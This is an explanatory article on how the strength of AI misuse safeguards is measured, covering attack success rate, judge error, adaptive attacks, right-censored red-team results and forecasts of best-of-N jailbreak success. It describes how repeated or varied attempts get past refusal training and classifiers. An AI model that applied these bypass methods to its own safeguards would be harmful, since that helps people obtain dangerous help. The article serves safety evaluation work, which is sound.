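# Measuring the strength of AI misuse safeguards beyond attack success rate

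## What are misuse safeguards, and what does an attack success rate count?

Misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers take to stop people from getting harmful help from an AI system, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon or working code for a cyberattack. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines them as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. A safeguard fails when someone finds a way of prompting the model that gets past it, which researchers call a jailbreak or a bypass. Developers and outside testers attack the systems themselves to find out how easily this happens, and they usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which the attack got past the safeguards.

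Most of this testing covers a few domains of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Testers in these domains worry most about the universal bypass, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need help with nearly all of them.

### The layers

Safeguards usually come in layers. The innermost is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, partly by showing it examples of known attacks. The next layer is classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen the model's traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design built at the AI company Anthropic, in which an input classifier checks the user's prompt and an output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it, so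 that the system can cut the reply off partway. The last layer is monitoring, in which the developer looks through past use for patterns of misuse and can close accounts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes all three layers on Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic also lists access controls, which limit who can use a model or a feature. No layer is enough on its own, so developers hope that an attack that gets past one will be stopped by the next.

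Safeguards also block innocent requests. Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A system that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, so an ASR means little without the refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

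Classifiers and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model on its own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people who download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Tests of a full set of layers therefore apply to hosted systems.

### How a test works

A test needs harmful requests, an attack, a system to attack and a judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a large study from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026.

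The team started with 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half stated a harmful purpose. The other half were technical questions that are dangerous to answer whatever the reason for asking, and outside specialists reviewed each of these. The review mattered because if the only harmful part of a request is its stated purpose, anyone can make the request innocent by deleting the purpose. The team also submitted the requests without an attack to see whether the models refused them. If a model answers a request without an attack, then getting an answer with the attack is not evidence that the attack works.

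The team assembled 1,500 attacks from publicly known techniques, 1,000 by combining techniques at random and 500 chosen by one experienced tester. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they screened the attacks on small samples of requests and kept only those that worked on at least half of a sample. They then ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as a universal bypass if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%).

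ASR also depends on the judge that decides which responses count as successes. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders, which scored each response for compliance, relevance to the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. A response counted as a success only if it passed all three. The team labelled 600 responses by hand to check the graders, which agreed with 89.0% of the labels. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the automated count is too low when bypasses are common. Other judges are much cruder, and the choice of judge can affect ASR more than anything else. For one type of attack, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ASR of 96.0% from a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% from one that graded the content of the answers.

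The last step is arithmetic. For *n* harmful requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if the judge counts the attack on request *i* as a success and 0 if not. Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests, each with the same attack applied, and the judge finds a harmful answer to 12 of them. The ASR is 12%.

Now suppose they try each of the 100 requests ten times, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread across 20 of the requests. The ASR is 20% if they count requests and 3% if they count attempts, and both figures are correct. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because published ASRs generally give the share of the attacker's goals that were met, not the share of attacks that worked. Nguyen and colleagues make the limit on attempts explicit in the common version,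 counting a request as a success if any of up to *K* responses to it passes the judge.

Attack success rate is useful for comparing versions of a system. Once the requests, attacks and judge exist, a developer can easily rerun the whole test after each change, and a difference between two runs has few possible causes. Sharma and colleagues tested a model with and without its classifiers, using attacks that they had kept out of the classifiers' training. The system refused more than 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. Since the attacks were the same in both runs, the classifiers are the most likely explanation for the gap.

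### Static and adaptive attacks

A result like that holds for the attacks in the set. Testers call an attack static if they fix it in advance, and adaptive if they adjust it to the system's responses. Timm and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the attacker learns from the target. An attack is still static if a program rewords the request once without seeing the reply, or if the tester sends a scripted follow-up whatever the model answered. It is adaptive if a program reads the reply, changes its approach and tries again.

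Real attackers adapt to the defenses they face, which can greatly raise the ASR. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero. Most then showed an ASR above 90%. Two that let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Some of the 12 defenses target a related problem, prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. Others target misuse by the user, and one of those had an ASR of 98% under adaptive attack.

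These numbers show that an attacker with ample resources can break the defenses. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and said they were not studying how hard each defense was to break. A defense with a 95% ASR in their tests could take minutes to break, or days of work on expensive hardware.

The gap between static and adaptive results is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest ASR, averaged across defenses on one small open model, rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. The static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive one from a subset of 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain some of the rise.

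Static tests are still used because they are affordable. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of the first edition of their standard because running a separate search against a live system for each of many attacks and requests would cost too much. They accept that the standard therefore sets only a minimum, and they expect static attacks to stall against the most robust systems, where adaptive attacks can still make progress.

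### What the percentage leaves out

Even an ASR from a strong adaptive test omits most of what one would want to know about the danger:

- It does not show how many attempts the attacker needed, since a success adds one to the count whether it took a single query or the whole budget (the limit that the test sets on the attacker's resources), as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes.
- It does not show what the attack cost in money and computing, although Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of breaking frontier models varies more than a hundredfold.
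- It does not show who carried out the attack, and a specialist with years of practice can produce the same percentage as a beginner with a copied prompt.
- It does not show whether the output was any use, because a model can comply with a request and get the chemistry wrong.
- It does not show how many topics the bypass opened, so that 20% across five domains can mean scattered successes everywhere or one domain with no protection at all.
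- It does not show how severe the successes were, and a routine security scan that the system should have blocked weighs as much as code for sabotaging a power grid.
- It does not show how long the bypass went on working, whether the developer closed it the next day or left it open for a year.

Several of these gaps concern effort, so the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* has testers estimate how much effort a malicious actor would need to evade the safeguards. Developers can then use the estimate in a model of the overall risk. Effort can be hard to measure, though, because testers may run out of time before they find a way past the safeguards.

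### When testers find nothing

Suppose a developer hires a tester to look for a universal bypass for 40 hours, and the tester finds none. We then know only that this tester needed more than 40 hours. Statisticians call such a result right-censored because the test stopped before the event occurred, so it gives only a lower bound on the time needed. The concept is part of survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use for studies that end while some patients are still alive.

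When some testers run out of time before finding a bypass, averaging everyone's times underestimates how long a bypass takes. Suppose four people get 40 hours each. One finds a bypass after 10 hours, another after 30, and two find nothing. Counting the last two as 40 hours gives an average of 30, which is too low because both would have needed longer. Leaving them out gives 20, which is even lower. An accurate summary is that half the testers succeeded within 30 hours and the other half needed more than 40. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies the same reasoning to automated tests by plotting, for each number of attack strategies tried, the probability that a system has resisted all of them.

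Some of the best-known results in the field are right-censored, meaning that testing ended before any attacker succeeded. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of their classifiers and get answers to ten dangerous questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had submitted a technique that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The team's central estimate was 4,720 hours, which is about 12 hours for each person invited, though more for each one who took part. A test like this could easily miss a bypass that takes one determined person 100 hours.

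Later work at Anthropic shows that such a bound may not hold for attackers outside the test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer system without a universal bypass. Testers in a paid programme had also found none in an earlier version, but expert testers outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result was still accurate for its participants, with the time and tools they had. A further reason for caution is that the AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

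The same limit applies to counts of attacks. Timm and colleagues found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they report only a minimum cost for finding one. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The team drew its random attacks from more than 100 million possible combinations. If the draws were representative, several hundred thousand untried combinations could still be working bypasses.

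## When can two attack success rates be compared?

People mostly use ASRs to compare one model with another, a defense with its previous version, or a new attack with an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published comparisons do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them, even when every percentage is calculated correctly.

They use a medical trial to illustrate the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better is about patients outside it, so the percentages are used as estimates of survival in a wider population. If the researchers had measured survival after two years for one treatment and three years for the other, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients had enrolled.

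A bypass's ASR estimates the probability that the bypass succeeds on a request drawn from the population of harmful requests attackers might make. That probability is well defined only once testers have specified what counts as a success, which requests matter, and what conditions the attacker works under. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that must both hold for two ASRs to be comparable. *Conceptual coherence* requires that a difference between the two underlying probabilities would be evidence for the claim at issue. *Measurement validity* requires that each ASR accurately measures its own probability. Confidence intervals do not help when either condition fails, because they account only for chance variation in the sample.

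### One try against 392

The main example of a failure of coherence comes from Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, they reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for an established attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They used the same model and judge for both, but they gave GCG one response per request. For their own attack, they sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings of the model, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one for the judge.

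The effect of the extra tries is easy to work out. Suppose an attack succeeds on any one try with probability $p$, so that it fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Here $n$ is the number of tries at one request, whereas in the earlier formula for ASR it was the number of requests. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has an ASR of 1% if it is tried once per request. If it is tried 392 times per request and any success counts, its ASR is about 98%, since $1-0.99^{392}$ is about 0.98. Both figures are legitimate. An attacker who can ask 392 times faces odds close to 98%, while one who would lose the account after a few attempts faces odds much closer to 1%. But it is a mistake to compare the two figures and conclude that one attack is better. For GCG, Chouldechova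 and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count a success if any of 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG generates along the way worked.

The formula can also be inverted. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a post from Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, uses $p \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR})^{1/n}$ to recover the rate per try from a published figure. When applied to a whole set of requests, both versions assume that all the requests are equally hard, which can be badly wrong. For example, 100 requests might have an ASR of 20% with one try each. If every request has a 20% chance of success per try, 49 tries each will succeed on practically all of them. But if 20 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the ASR after 49 tries is still 20%.

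Chouldechova and colleagues saw this difference when they reran Huang and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2 with 49 responses per request at each setting. The ASR for single responses stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's responses. At higher temperatures, some requests became less likely to succeed while many that had almost no chance gained a small one, so the average hardly changed. Over 49 tries, many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once. Huang and colleagues had attributed the high ASR to the settings themselves, but the rerun suggests it came from combining settings that add randomness with many tries.

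Repeating a plain request many times can rival a purpose-built attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models. They counted an attack as successful if any of about 50 tries worked, but gave the unmodified requests only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any attack and at a very high temperature, and got an ASR of 83%. In the original comparison, the best attack reached 88% on that model and most of the others less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Anyone who reports the best of 50 tries for a new attack should first show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

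Readers often cannot tell which count a paper used, because definitions are vague and the published code frequently omits the calculation. The label "Top-1 ASR" has meant both the share of requests on which any version of the attack worked and the ASR of the single best version. Researchers also differ on whether to tune an attack on the test requests or on separate ones, and on whether one prompt must be used for every request. Each of these choices changes which probability the ASR estimates.

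### Harmless requests and uneven judges

Two ASRs can be meant to estimate the same probability and still estimate it badly. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the judge counted between 31% and 52% of the unmodified requests as successes, depending on the model, and over 80% in some categories. One reason is that many of the requests were fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category as a sign that the policy was failing.

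ASRs from different domains can also be hard to compare because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests. If a test pairs easy questions about adult content with hard ones about hate speech, the difference in ASR would reflect the difficulty of the questions. The comparison makes sense if testers draw each domain's requests from what users really ask, because the ASRs then describe how often the system fails in ordinary use.

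Judges cause trouble when they make different mistakes on different systems. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes, the expected result is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. Promptfoo gives error rates that produce this result: a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other. Such differences in judge error can also change how attacks rank. Multiplying an ASR by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct removes most of the false alarms, according to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (2026). *A Coin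 Flip for Safety* (2026) reports one case in which this correction moved the attack with the highest reported ASR to last place.

### How far the settings move the number

Nguyen and colleagues measured these effects by running eight attacks on 50 harmful requests against three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used three judges: a check for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. Averaged over all attacks and models, the ASR was 68.3% with the phrase check, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with the grading model. The gap between the last two was much larger for one attack, which had an ASR of 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the grading model. The attack that ranked first of the eight under both the phrase check and the classifier came last under the grading model.

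An attack's settings mattered about as much. On Vicuna, the grading model gave an ASR of 64% for an attack that rewrites the request and 32% for another, DeepInception. The rewriting attack had run five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had received one response per request. When the team allowed each at most five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so its drop could be due to fewer responses, a narrower search or both. The two attacks also still used different amounts of computing, since the rewriting attack makes extra calls to a model between responses.

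The team sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack, at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. With one response per request, none of the judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% under the phrase check, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the grading model. An informal manual check gave about 42%. Some responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. As with attacks, more tries give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes would, over 50 independent tries per request, produce a false success on about 39.5% of requests that had no real one.

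The experiment tested old or small models on a short list of requests. The team ran it in full only once and did not test for statistical significance, and the grading model had also helped to build or steer two of the attacks. The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. The reversals are harder to dismiss, since they show that a change of procedure alone can reverse a ranking.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that testers separately report how far the response complied, how severe the harm would be, what resources the attack used, and how sensitive the result is to the settings. They also want results at several budgets, with the unmodified requests given as many tries as the attack. They advise against merging these measures into one score because that would hide each one's contribution.

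Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, offer measures of how much ASR depends on an attack's settings. They ran one attack in nine configurations, keeping the requests, judge and target model fixed. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration had an ASR of 69% and the average was 39.7%. One measure is the gap between the best and the average divided by the best, which is 0.425 here and would be 0 if all configurations did equally well. Another is the share of requests on which at least one configuration worked, which was 88%. For a different attack with 36 configurations, the best ASR was 81%, the average was about 16%, and this share was 100%.

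The combined share is useful to a defender, who has to worry about an attacker willing to try everything. But it counts any success among many tries, so it grows as testers add configurations. Comparing the 88% from nine configurations with the 100% from 36 would therefore repeat the mistake in the comparison with GCG.

### Reproducing published attacks

A published ASR would be more useful if other researchers could at least reproduce it under the same conditions. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that reads a paper about an attack and writes working code for it. They reproduced 30 attacks, 22 with help from the original code and eight from the paper alone. They tested each attack with the original paper's requests, target model and settings, and with its judge where feasible.

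On average, the reproduced ASR was 0.26 percentage points above the published one, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, and the typical gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. The team gave the agents another round of work whenever a reproduction fell more than 10 points short but did nothing similar when one came out too high, which pulls the average upwards. Even so, most published figures held up reasonably well when reproduced under the original conditions.

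Reproducing an attack's reported success rate can take more than the paper's text. For five of the attacks, the team compared reproductions based on the text alone with reproductions that could also use the original researchers' code. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the original papers reported 77.0%. For one complicated attack, the code added 48.6 percentage points. The details missing from the papers were mostly small, such as default values, the exact wording of prompts and the rules for retrying. If a researcher rebuilds a rival's attack from its description and reports that a new attack beats it, the difference may come from flaws in the reproduction.

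Fang and colleagues then tested all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. A model's average ASR depended heavily on the choice of attacks. GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average, at about 9%. Half the attacks never succeeded against it, but one succeeded on 82% of the requests. The model would have looked safer if the benchmark had left out that attack, and much less safe if it had included several similar ones.

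The attacks had different budgets, which is an important limit on the comparison. The team kept the budget from each attack's own paper because they wanted faithful reproductions. To account for this, they plotted ASR against the average number of tokens (units of text that a model processes) that each attack used per request. PAIR and GTA had high ASRs but used far more tokens than most attacks. ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR did comparably well with far fewer. A ranking by ASR alone would not show this difference, which could matter a good deal to an attacker who pays by the token.

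### A fixed protocol

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that attack success rate (ASR) works well enough if everyone uses the same requests, attacks and judge. MLCommons is a consortium that publishes shared AI benchmarks. The team acknowledges the criticisms of ASR but keeps it because it is familiar, easy to interpret and allows comparison with earlier work. They report it within a controlled design.

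One study tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests in 11 categories. Each model received every request in its plain form and rewritten by known attacks, and the same judge scored both. The main result is the *resilience gap*, the share of safe responses to the plain requests minus the share under attack. Across all models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. Pairing the requests partly solves the problem of innocent ones, because a request that the model answers in both forms adds nothing to the gap.

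The gap between a model's rates of unsafe responses with and without an attack can also be hard to interpret. Three models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. They may be robust, they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or they may refuse anything that looks like a known attack, regardless of what it asks for. The judge also made more errors than the team wanted, and the team is withholding each model's results by category until it can report them with margins of error.

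Even two versions of the same benchmark may not be comparable. Version 0.5 reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models, and a later version reported 7.57. The team warns against reading this fall as a large improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The ASRs of individual attacks also differed from those in the original papers, which used other definitions of success and often older models.

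Chouldechova and colleagues go further and argue that attack success rates may not be comparable even when the tests are identical. The judge may err more often on one model than on another. A developer may also have unknowingly trained a newer model on the benchmark's requests, so that the test no longer measures the same thing. MLCommons keeps its attacks and rewritten requests secret partly for this reason. Comparison does not strictly require identical procedures either. A test of a system for Canada would need different requests in English and French, but the results could still be comparable if both versions applied the same definition of harm.

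A fixed protocol can support a comparison between models tested on the same edition of a benchmark, provided that the judge is about equally accurate on each model. The comparison holds only for the amount of attacker effort the test allows. In the MLCommons benchmark, the attacker submits each prompt once and never follows up. A model could do well there and still comply with a harmful request when someone repeats it, as Llama 2 did when Nguyen and colleagues asked it 100 times.

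## How does an attacker's success grow with repeated attempts?

Testers can show how the number of attempts changes the result with a success-versus-budget curve, which plots the share of harmful requests bypassed against the budget spent. For a budget of $B$ attempts per request and a test with $m$ requests, the height of the curve is

$$\mathrm{ASR}@B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i(B)$$

where $s_i(B)$ is 1 if at least one of the first $B$ attempts on request *i* succeeds and 0 if not. An ordinary ASR is the height of the curve at one budget. Reading the curve the other way gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to get through on, say, half the requests.

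Testers can draw the curve without a separate run for each budget. If they made $M$ attempts on a request and $k$ of them succeeded, the probability that $N$ attempts drawn at random from those $M$ include at least one success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

and the average over all requests is the height of the curve at $N$. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this works only up to the number of attempts the testers made. The attempts also have to differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one of their own attacks had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness turned off, so the 100 attempts amounted to one attempt copied. They reran the whole experiment, and they recommend checking how many of the responses are distinct.

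### Queries per success

A shorter summary is queries per success, the number of attempts an attacker needs for the first success. When some requests never succeed, the mean is misleading in the same way as the average of testers' hours. Suppose 90 of 100 requests succeed on the first attempt and the other ten never do. The mean is 1 if the ten are left out. If each of them is counted at the attempt limit, the mean is 10.9 with a limit of 100 and 100.9 with a limit of 1,000, although the system is the same.

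Researchers differ on whether to include failed attacks when they report how many attempts an attack takes. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) include them and count each as using the full budget. They tested Best-of-N, an attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one gets through, on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a limit of 100 calls. It took 64.2 calls per request on average. The 45.5% of requests on which the attack failed contributed 45.5 of those calls, because each counted as 100. The successful requests took about 34 calls on average. Zhang and colleagues instead take the median over successful requests alone. By that measure, a defense that fails quickly on three requests looks weaker than one that fails slowly on ninety.

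The median over all the requests avoids the problem, because requests that never succeeded can be ranked last without an exact number of attempts. In the example, the median is 1 whatever the limit on attempts. If fewer than half the requests succeed within 100 attempts, the tester can report that the median is more than 100. The median is the number of attempts at which the curve reaches 50%, so only the rest of the curve shows how the hardest half of the requests fared.

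### Curves that cross

Which of two defenses is stronger can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose Defense A fails 5% of the time on every request, independently on each attempt, while Defense B always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest. As the attacker goes from one attempt per request to ten, the share of requests that succeed rises from 5% to about 40% against A but stays at 10% against B.

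| Attempts per request | Requests bypassed, Defense A | Requests bypassed, Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10% |

Defense A looks twice as strong as Defense B after one attempt, but B is stronger from the third attempt onward. Queries per success would still favour A, since a bypass takes 20 attempts on average against A and one against B on the requests where B fails. However, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds on almost every request against A and only a tenth of requests against B. A is the better choice if the developer closes accounts after two suspicious prompts and attackers cannot easily open new ones.

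Zhang and colleagues found that one defense's large advantage on single attempts disappeared after repeated attempts. They compared two defenses on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. SAGE instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, and LlamaGuard-3 is a separate classifier that screens the request first. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%, so an attempt was about 20 times as likely to succeed against the classifier. After 100 attempts per request, attackers had succeeded on 12 of 100 requests against SAGE and 10 of 100 against the classifier. That difference is probably noise, since a similar SAGE test gave 15 one time and 8 the next.

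SAGE's verdicts vary more between attempts than LlamaGuard-3's. SAGE's verdict is part of the model's own randomly sampled output, so each attempt gets a new verdict. When the team turned off sampling, the number of requests on which attacks succeeded against Gemma with SAGE fell from 12 to 0, while the number for undefended Gemma fell only from 97 to 74. LlamaGuard-3 usually gives the same verdict on the same prompt. In tests with a Llama model, the team sent one fixed prompt 100 times for each request. The classifier let every copy through on 10 requests and none on 86, almost exactly as Defense B does.

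The same classifier behaved more like Defense A when the attacker varied the prompt. Only 2.6% of the varied prompts got past it, against 13.2% of the fixed ones, but at least one varied prompt got past on 53 requests, compared with 14 for fixed prompts. The model behind the classifier then refused most of what came through, leaving 16 bypassed requests with varied prompts and 13 with fixed ones. Testers therefore can't assume that a defense's curve will have the same shape against a different attack.

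### When requests differ in difficulty

The formula $1-(1-p)^n$ fits Defense A, but whenever requests vary in difficulty, using their average success rate as $p$ overestimates success from repeated attempts. Suppose half of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. The average is 5.05%, so the formula predicts an ASR of 99.4% after 100 attempts. The true ASR is about 55%, because nearly all the easy requests have succeeded at least once but fewer than a tenth of the hard ones have. After 1,000 attempts, the true ASR is about 82%.

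Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* using records of repeated attacks on several commercial models with 159 harmful requests. Each request individually followed the formula, but the average success rate rose much more slowly because a few requests had a tiny chance of success and went thousands of attempts without succeeding.

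They also proved that if the density of requests with success probability $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ as $p$ approaches zero, then $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$, with ASR averaged over requests, shrinks in proportion to $N^{-b}$ for large $N$. This is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Under mild conditions the converse also holds. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the data. Its ASR rose faster than any power law because attacks on every request succeeded within the budget of attempts, leaving no extremely hard requests to slow the average down.

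The hardest requests therefore determine the upper part of the curve, but a short test measures them worst. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 90% chance of failing all 100 attempts, and one with a 0.01% chance of success has about a 99% chance, so 100 attempts can hardly distinguish the two. Kazdan and colleagues suggest using more of the attempts on the requests that have proved hardest so far.

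### Forecasting a larger budget

Running 10,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer. In December 2024 Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, introduced the Best-of-N attack and fitted its results with

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per request and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model. If $b$ is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cuts $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ in half, which would take an ASR of 25% to 50%, and a hundred times as many would take it to about 71%. With text prompts, the attack reached 41% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A single plain request had succeeded 0.6% of the time.

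Forecasts of the attack success rate at 10,000 attempts, based on the first 1,000, were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text and 4.6 across text, images and audio. They were consistently too low where the final rate was high.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the differences between requests. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$ this gives

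$$\mathrm{ASR}@N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Since the fraction in front doesn't depend on $N$, testers can replace it with a measured result. If they have measured the ASR at a small budget $n$, the forecast is

$$\mathrm{ASR}@N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

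Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.4. Increasing the budget to 1,000 attempts multiplies the remaining 40% by $0.1^{0.4}$, or about 0.4, so the forecast ASR is 84%. With a larger $\alpha$, the remaining share shrinks faster. Solving the same formula for $N$ estimates the budget needed to reach a chosen ASR, which in this example is about 18,000 attempts for 95%.

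Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, with 159 requests and 10,000 recorded attempts on each. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. A simple baseline, which assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts can never succeed, had an average error of 12.04 points. SABER's forecasts are good, but half of the true values were above 97%, which leaves little room for error. Its worst error was 6.05 points, a forecast of 82.5% against a true value of 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is dangerous for a defender because it understates the risk. The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine combinations. The other three had borderline results or too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

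In their work on SAGE, Zhang and colleagues modified SABER to allow for requests that never succeed and fitted it by a simpler method. After 100 attempts, the fit gave attack success rates of 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% on three models, while the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. Because the fit was poor even on the data used to produce it, they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. Their modifications may be partly responsible for the poor fit.

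*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) put the power law to a harder test, with 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests against two small open-weight Qwen models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, with no sign of settling, whereas a power law requires the same exponent at every budget. A forecast that fixes the exponent early will therefore underestimate the attacker's success, which fits the errors that Hughes and Feng and their colleagues found.

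Biroli proposes a different model with five parameters, in which the difficulty of requests follows a roughly log-normal distribution. He fitted this model, a power law and SABER's Beta distribution to results from the first 100 altered versions of each request, then compared their forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions. His model's forecasts were off by 5% to 23%, depending on the target model and the judge, the Beta distribution's by 26% to 95%, and the power law's by a factor of 1.4 to 20.

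A 95% error in the forecast share of unbroken requests has little effect on the ASR when that share is small. If 1% of requests are still unbroken and the forecast is 2%, the predicted ASR is 98% instead of 99%. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether safeguards will hold against the last few dangerous requests. Biroli also collected 300 responses to each of the 100 altered versions of a request, so he used 30,000 responses per request to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. The comparison covers small models and one set of requests, and he designed the forecasting model that performed best.

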